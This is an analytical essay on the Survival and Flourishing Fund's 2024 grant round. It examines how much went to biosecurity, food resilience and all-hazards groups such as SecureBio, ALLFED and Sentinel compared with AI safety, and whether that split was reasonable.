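All-hazards planning can limit the damage from a pandemic, but it won't stop someone from ordering dangerous DNA, so work on particular risks is still necessary. A plan meant to cover everything can also end up too vague to use. All-hazards planning works best for services people need after almost any disaster.

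The 2022 US law requires the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of FEMA, the federal disaster agency, to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic risk. The research organisation RAND (2024) produced an assessment for them that covers asteroids, nuclear war, climate change, pandemics, supervolcanoes and AI.

Founders Pledge's *Reduce Global Catastrophic Risks this Giving Season* credits Global Shield with action in Congress that led to RAND's assessment. This probably overstates Global Shield's role, since the 2022 law already required an assessment. Founders Pledge's *Reducing global risks* describes a more modest role. In September 2024, before RAND published its assessment, Global Shield held a summit where members of Congress and people from FEMA and RAND discussed how to put the law into practice.

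The more plausible success is a review of the government's continuity plans, which set out how agencies keep working when they lose buildings, staff or communications in a disaster. Founders Pledge says the existing plans are outdated and that Global Shield worked with Congress to make a new review mandatory. This evidence comes from a supporter, since Founders Pledge and six of its members gave $550,000 to launch Global Shield. Someone would also still have to rewrite the plans after the review.

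SFF gave Global Shield $424,000, mostly from the Freedom Track. Open Philanthropy's *Global Shield* records a further $2.32 million over two years for work that would start in the United States and Australia. SFF's grant was more than a third of Open Philanthropy's funding per year, a much larger share than in SecureBio's case. Open Philanthropy listed its funding under both AI and biosecurity, which supports counting Global Shield as a mixed organisation.

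The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, which studies AI as well as other risks, received $53,000. It makes a similar case for research. *Towards an Integrated Assessment of Global Catastrophic Risk* (2018), by its founders, Baum and Barrett, proposes combining several lines of research in one analysis that can guide practical decisions. This might matter for decisions about food reserves, for example. Reserves could save lives after a volcanic eruption as well as after a nuclear war, so a study of nuclear war alone would understate their value.

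### Sentinel and early warning

Sentinel tries to detect catastrophes early enough for people to respond. Its software scans millions of news items a week. Language models sort the items first, and then a team of human forecasters, recruited from the well-known forecasting group Samotsvety, examines what looks important and estimates how likely it is to get worse.

If the forecasters think the risk is high enough, they alert a second team to respond to the emergency. The forecasters can keep updating their estimates while that team acts. Sentinel's examples of events that might escalate include the invasion of Ukraine, cyberattacks and North Korean missile tests.

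The public sees this work mainly through a weekly newsletter. An August 2025 issue covered new US tariffs, hunger in Gaza and the spread of the viral diseases Crimean-Congo haemorrhagic fever and chikungunya. *US seizes Iranian cargo ship, Iran-US peace talks uncertain, cyberattack estimates* (Sempere, 2026), published in April 2026, was the sixteenth issue of that year.

Unlike SecureBio's wastewater monitoring, Sentinel can usually detect a problem only after someone has written about it. But it can also watch for wars and cyberattacks, and extending it to a new kind of threat costs little.

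Sentinel's warnings are hard to evaluate because global catastrophes are rare. Even if the chance of one were 1 in 1,000 every week, the average wait would be nearly twenty years. Outsiders can check Sentinel's forecasts of smaller events, such as whether a ceasefire holds, but skill at those may not carry over to much rarer ones. The response team is even harder to judge without a crisis to test it.

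Sentinel received $131,000, including $130,000 from the Main Track, so it had at least one strong supporter there. ALLFED's troubles worried someone at Sentinel, who commented under Denkenberger's appeal that those troubles showed the need to depend less on large donors. The commenter planned to ask more readers to pay for subscriptions.

### The Centre for Long-Term Resilience and other mixed organisations

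The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a London think tank, received $1,083,000, almost as much as the seven groups that work mainly outside AI received together. Its two main subjects, according to Longterm Wiki, are AI and biosecurity. The AI work covers misuse, unintended behaviour and effects on society, and the biosecurity work covers pandemics, biological weapons and research that could help or harm. The Centre also advises on how governments identify extreme risks and decide who should prepare for them.

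The grant is hard to divide between these subjects because they overlap. Advice on stopping AI models from helping someone build a biological weapon concerns both AI and biosecurity, and better risk management would help with either.

Open Philanthropy listed its own $5,119,246 grant to the Centre under biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. This suggests the Centre's biosecurity work is substantial, but the grant was for general support, so it doesn't show how the Centre spent the money. If half of SFF's grant paid for work outside AI, that half would be about $540,000, more than SecureBio, SecureDNA and Blueprint received combined.

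Longview Philanthropy ($522,000) advises donors, so the value of a grant to it depends largely on where those donors' money goes. Some of it goes to work outside AI. For example, Longview funded an ALLFED project to promote food resilience among US policymakers in 2025. According to ALLFED, Longview and Founders Pledge are the only funders still active on nuclear risk within effective altruism, a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good.

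The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance ($364,000) works in Geneva to help policymakers reduce global catastrophic risks. It paid for the literature review and survey behind *Hazards with Escalation Potential* (2023), a report by the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) on hazards that could grow into global catastrophes. The report predates the 2024 grant, but it shows that the institute's work goes well beyond AI.

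Three of the other mixed organisations try to influence policy in particular countries. Langsikt ($199,000) is a think tank in Oslo. Görlitz, Grimm and colleagues include it in a directory of biosecurity organisations and compare it to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. Good Ancestors Policy ($171,000) works in Australia. Pour Demain ($70,000), a Swiss think tank, got its whole grant from the Synthetic Mean Recommender. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology ($278,000) uses the law to make risky technologies safer.

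SFF also recommended $33,000 for the Balsa Policy Institute, a small US policy group. Like the Charter Cities Institute, it does not work mainly on catastrophes.

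## How the round weighed these causes against AI safety

The 2024 rules reserved no money for any cause. Funding for biosecurity and food resilience depended on what the twelve Recommenders thought of each applicant and what they thought Tallinn wanted.

### Tallinn's priorities

The Survival and Flourishing Fund referred applicants to a statement of Tallinn's philanthropic priorities. A critic later described part of it in an online discussion, telling Tallinn that his priorities for restraining AI were too weak. The critic listed them as liability laws, labelling requirements, veto committees, certification of data centres, speed limits and a global off-switch. Tallinn replied that the list was more than a year old and badly needed an update, so the 2024 Recommenders probably worked from the same one. The critic discussed only AI, so it is unclear whether the statement also mentioned pandemics.

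In the same discussion Tallinn, an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, described his policy as roughly "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". Recommenders did not have to follow his priorities. The Survival and Flourishing Fund says that donors' priorities play a "guiding role" and that assessors sometimes support work outside them. But Zvi describes the Recommenders' job as judging how worthwhile each donation would be given Tallinn's goals. A Recommender who took that literally would have favoured AI even if they worried more about pandemics.

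Tallinn also gives through a smaller group that favours AI even more. According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*, the group consists of Tallinn, two SFF advisers and two to five anonymous voters. They made 28 grants in 2024, worth about $16.6 million, not far short of the main round's total. The largest was $4 million for Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal. Longview Philanthropy, one of the mixed organisations, got $700,000, but no grant went to a biosecurity or food resilience group. Tallinn says about half of his philanthropy doesn't appear in SFF's list of grants, so he may have supported such groups elsewhere.

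### Which track paid

Freedom Track Recommenders gave more to the seven groups outside AI than the Main Track did, from a budget less than a third the size. Judging by its description, the Freedom Track seemed an unlikely source of funding for work on disasters, since its objectives covered free speech, individual liberties and self-governing territories. The Fairness Track seemed unlikely too, with objectives covering monopolies, discrimination and a greater say over AI for most of the world's people.

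| Recipient | Main Track | Freedom Track | Synthetic Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | $134,000 | $99,000 | $22,000 |
| SecureDNA | $100,000 | $3,000 | $25,000 |
| Blueprint Biosecurity | $0 | $78,000 | $0 |
| Global Shield | $39,000 | $353,000 | $32,000 |
| Sentinel | $130,000 | $0 | $1,000 |
| ALLFED | $0 | $65,000 | $49,000 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute | $0 | $53,000 | $0 |
| *Total* | *$403,000* | *$651,000* | *$129,000* |
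| *Share of the budget* | *3.4%* | *19.8%* | *7.6%* |

The Fairness Track gave these groups nothing.

Much of the difference comes from one grant, the $353,000 to Global Shield. It was the Freedom Track's largest, just ahead of $352,000 for the AI Futures Project, which forecasts the development of AI. Without Global Shield, the Freedom Track's share falls to about 9%. The Main Track gave the three biosecurity groups more money than the Freedom Track did, $234,000 against $180,000, but a smaller share of its budget, 2% against 5.5%.

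The Main Track also looks less focused on AI when the mixed organisations are included. It gave these seven organisations $2.53 million of the $2.69 million they received, including almost all of the money for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience. The Freedom Track gave them $12,000. If half of the mixed money paid for work outside AI, about 14% of the Main Track's money went to such work, compared with 20% of the Freedom Track's. If all of it did, the Main Track's share was higher, at 25%. Main Track Recommenders seem to have been willing to fund work on other risks, mostly at organisations that also worked on AI.

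Unusually, ALLFED received 43% of its grant through the Synthetic Mean Recommender, which was based on the average valuation, but nothing from any of the six Main Track Recommenders. This suggests that quite a few Recommenders saw some value in funding ALLFED but did not rank it near the top of their lists.

### What the Recommenders wrote

Six of the twelve Recommenders let SFF publish their names. Zvi and Nell Watson served on the Freedom Track, Irene Solaiman on the Fairness Track, and Scott Alexander, Benjamin Todd and Deger Turan on the Main Track. Zvi and Todd have written about the round at some length, and neither argues that biosecurity deserved little funding.

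Zvi ranked applications higher if they made an explicit case for freedom, but found few of them, so much of the money could go to whatever seemed best. Pandemic work could also count as pro-freedom. Zvi calls Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that sped up COVID-19 vaccines, the most pro-freedom thing of the previous five years. This makes the Freedom Track's support for Blueprint less surprising, though Zvi doesn't explain individual grants.

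Time pressure favoured AI. When Zvi first served as a Recommender in 2021, it seemed reasonable to hold money back for better opportunities. By 2024 Zvi thought that AI as capable as people, and then far more capable, might arrive "scarily soon", and that governments would soon settle how to regulate it, so Zvi wanted to spend faster. The round also received more than twice as many applications as in 2021, and their quality was higher. Zvi couldn't fund all the groups that seemed obviously worth the money.

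Zvi tried to favour groups that other funders find hard to assess. Zvi rated METR, which tests advanced AI models for dangerous abilities, lower for large sums because its good work was already well known and it could raise money elsewhere, but still wanted to give such groups small amounts as an endorsement. The same reasoning would count against a large grant to SecureBio, which already had large donors. Zvi recommends groups working on biological threats to donors who want a solid choice that can use a lot of money.

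Todd, in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, gives a financial reason for the tilt toward AI safety. More than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, which had recently stopped funding several kinds of AI work. Todd guesses that the affected groups could reach only about a quarter of the available philanthropic money, and estimates that the standard they faced in the SFF round was 1.5 to 3 times higher. On this account, Recommenders were replacing funding that AI safety had just lost, and money that might have gone to SecureBio had an unusually good alternative use.

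But Todd, a Main Track Recommender, also thought SecureBio got too little. Todd calls it one of the best groups working on biological risk, especially where biology and AI meet, and would have been happy to see it get $1 million, about four times its grant. Todd doesn't say why it got less, but a Recommender's own budget may have run out first.

In a 2026 post, Alexander, the blogger behind Astral Codex Ten, describes SFF's recent rounds as focused on making AI go well. *Jaan Tallinn*, a page on a wiki about the blog, reproduces the post.

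### What a larger budget would have bought

SFF's simulations of a larger budget also show how the Recommenders ranked these groups. With an extra $5 million, the published list shows $0 for SecureBio, SecureDNA and Blueprint. With an extra $10 million, it shows $290,000 for the three combined and $640,000 for the Center for AI Safety alone.

The zeros probably understate how well biosecurity did. The Survival and Flourishing Fund published a recommendation only if it was at least $100,000 or at least 10% of what the organisation had asked for. The amounts listed under the extra $5 million add up to $2.9 million, so more than $2 million of simulated money went to grants too small to publish. Some of it could have gone to biosecurity. The list for the extra $10 million is more complete, with amounts adding up to $8.1 million.

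In that larger simulation, the three groups get 2.9% of the new money, compared with 2.4% in the real round, so adding money would not have changed the balance between biosecurity and AI much. ALLFED doesn't appear in the list. Todd warns that the simulation isn't very reliable, because Recommenders put less thought into what they would do with money beyond the expected budget.

### Before and after 2024

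The 2024 grants were low compared with other years. The table is based on the Survival and Flourishing Fund's running list and shows Tallinn's money, except in the last column. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, joined Tallinn as a donor in 2026.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026, Tallinn | 2026, Moskovitz |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SecureBio | $548,000 | $254,000 | $754,000 | $31,000 | $896,000 |
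| SecureDNA | $835,000 | $128,000 | $1,500,000 | $30,000 | $662,000 |
| ALLFED | $1,159,000 | $113,000 | $30,000 | $19,000 | $562,000 |

SFF lists a further $92,000 from Tallinn for ALLFED in 2026 separately from the main amount.

Between 2023 and 2024, SecureBio's grant fell by 54%, SecureDNA's by 85% and ALLFED's by 90%. The two biosecurity groups' grants then recovered. SecureDNA's 2025 grant was almost twelve times its 2024 one, so the 2024 figure is weak evidence of a lasting judgment on DNA screening. A new panel of Recommenders may have seen the group differently, or SecureDNA may have asked for more.

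Biosecurity got about 7.5% of the $34.2 million round in 2025 and AI about 86%, according to an independent count. The count's low estimate for biosecurity was 6.6%, up from 2.4% in 2024. Funding for other catastrophes fell. Global Shield, Sentinel, ALLFED and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute received $721,000 between them in 2024. By the same count, work on catastrophes other than AI and pandemics received between $30,000 and $292,000 in 2025, and the $30,000 went to ALLFED. The tilt towards AI was therefore not a steady move away from every other cause, since biosecurity did badly only in 2024, while food resilience and all-hazards work did badly in both years.

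In 2026 Moskovitz supplied about 96% of the money for SecureBio and SecureDNA. Tallinn may still have been interested in them but thought his money would do more elsewhere, given how much Moskovitz was giving. The two groups together got about 2.5% of a $63.6 million main round, close to biosecurity's share in 2024. SFF also announced three themed rounds for 2026, so the main round may not include all of its giving that year.

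Good Ventures is Moskovitz's foundation, so the 2026 grants gave SecureBio more money without making it less dependent on his fortune. Open Philanthropy, which advises Good Ventures, turned down ALLFED's appeal in 2025, but a year later SFF's Recommenders directed $562,000 of Moskovitz's money to the charity.

### Was the split reasonable?

The first argument for putting most of the money into AI is urgency. A donor's essay, *Where I Am Donating in 2024* (2024), calls AI the most important source of existential risk and expresses doubt that researchers will learn to control superintelligent AI before it arrives. If that is right, work on AI can't wait. A short deadline also makes preparing for rare natural disasters less valuable. Suppose the chance of an eruption large enough to cause a global famine is 1 in 1,000 each year. The chance of one is almost 5% over fifty years, but only about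 0.5% over the next five. If AI will transform the world within five years, for better or worse, a plan to feed people after an eruption has little time to be useful.

The urgency argument depends on AI transforming the world soon. Tallinn calls his own expectations about AI timing "quite uncertain", and if the transformation takes several decades, ALLFED's food plan keeps most of its value. The argument is also weak for engineered pandemics, because AI models with more knowledge of virology than virologists could make an attack easier. Faster progress in AI is therefore a reason to screen DNA orders sooner. Urgency is a fair reason for cutting ALLFED, but a poor one for cutting SecureDNA almost as deeply.

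A better reason to give biosecurity little is that other donors were already funding it. Open Philanthropy supported SecureBio and Blueprint. Founders Pledge recommended Blueprint to its donors and, according to SoGive, recommended SecureBio too. If Todd is right about Good Ventures, many AI groups had just lost access to their field's largest donor. An extra $100,000 could easily have mattered more to one of them than to SecureBio, whose income exceeded its spending by millions that year.

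This can't explain ALLFED's grant, because Good Ventures had never supported ALLFED. Todd lists nuclear security among the areas Good Ventures left out, and considers it less cost-effective on average than AI work but suspects it contains some good opportunities. Recommenders who wanted to fill gaps therefore had one here as well. Todd also points out that when an AI safety group gets 80% of its money from one donor, other donors can do good just by spreading the risk. The same applies to any group that relies heavily on Open Philanthropy.

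A simpler defence is that the money was Tallinn's, and a donor who thinks AI is the greatest danger has every right to spend accordingly. That answers a complaint that the round was unfair to other causes, but it doesn't show that the division reduced total risk as much as possible, which is what SFF's method of comparing marginal dollars is meant to achieve.

Unstable funding for recipients is a stronger objection than unfairness. ALLFED received $1.15 million through SFF in 2021, $427,000 in 2022, $1.16 million in 2023, $113,000 in 2024 and $30,000 in 2025. A research group can't sensibly hire and dismiss people to match such changes. Part of the instability comes from the changing panels, and part from Tallinn's wealth. He says that he can't easily turn much of it into cash and that cryptocurrency prices also affect his giving. His pledge for 2020 to 2024 depended on the price of ether.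 For 2024 he had promised 20,000 times the year's lowest price, or $42 million.

A donor can change direction without cutting a long-standing recipient by 90% in one round. Two years of shrinking grants would have cost Tallinn a few hundred thousand dollars and given ALLFED time to look for other supporters. Guaranteed budgets would be a bad solution, because they would protect weak groups along with good ones and leave less for new applicants.

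Depending on a champion adds to the uncertainty. The three members of the Freedom Track provided the full grants to Blueprint and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, so a different choice of three people could have left both with little or nothing. The usual reply is that champions protect unpopular causes. The results support this, since the Synthetic Mean gave neither group any money. It might have given them a little if the Freedom Track hadn't funded them first, but probably less than the Freedom Track did.

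However, a Recommender's support lasts only as long as the panel. Blueprint, Global Shield, Sentinel and the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute do not appear on SFF's lists of recipients for 2025 and 2026. Some may not have applied, but any that did received no further grant in those years, despite a Recommender's enthusiasm in 2024.
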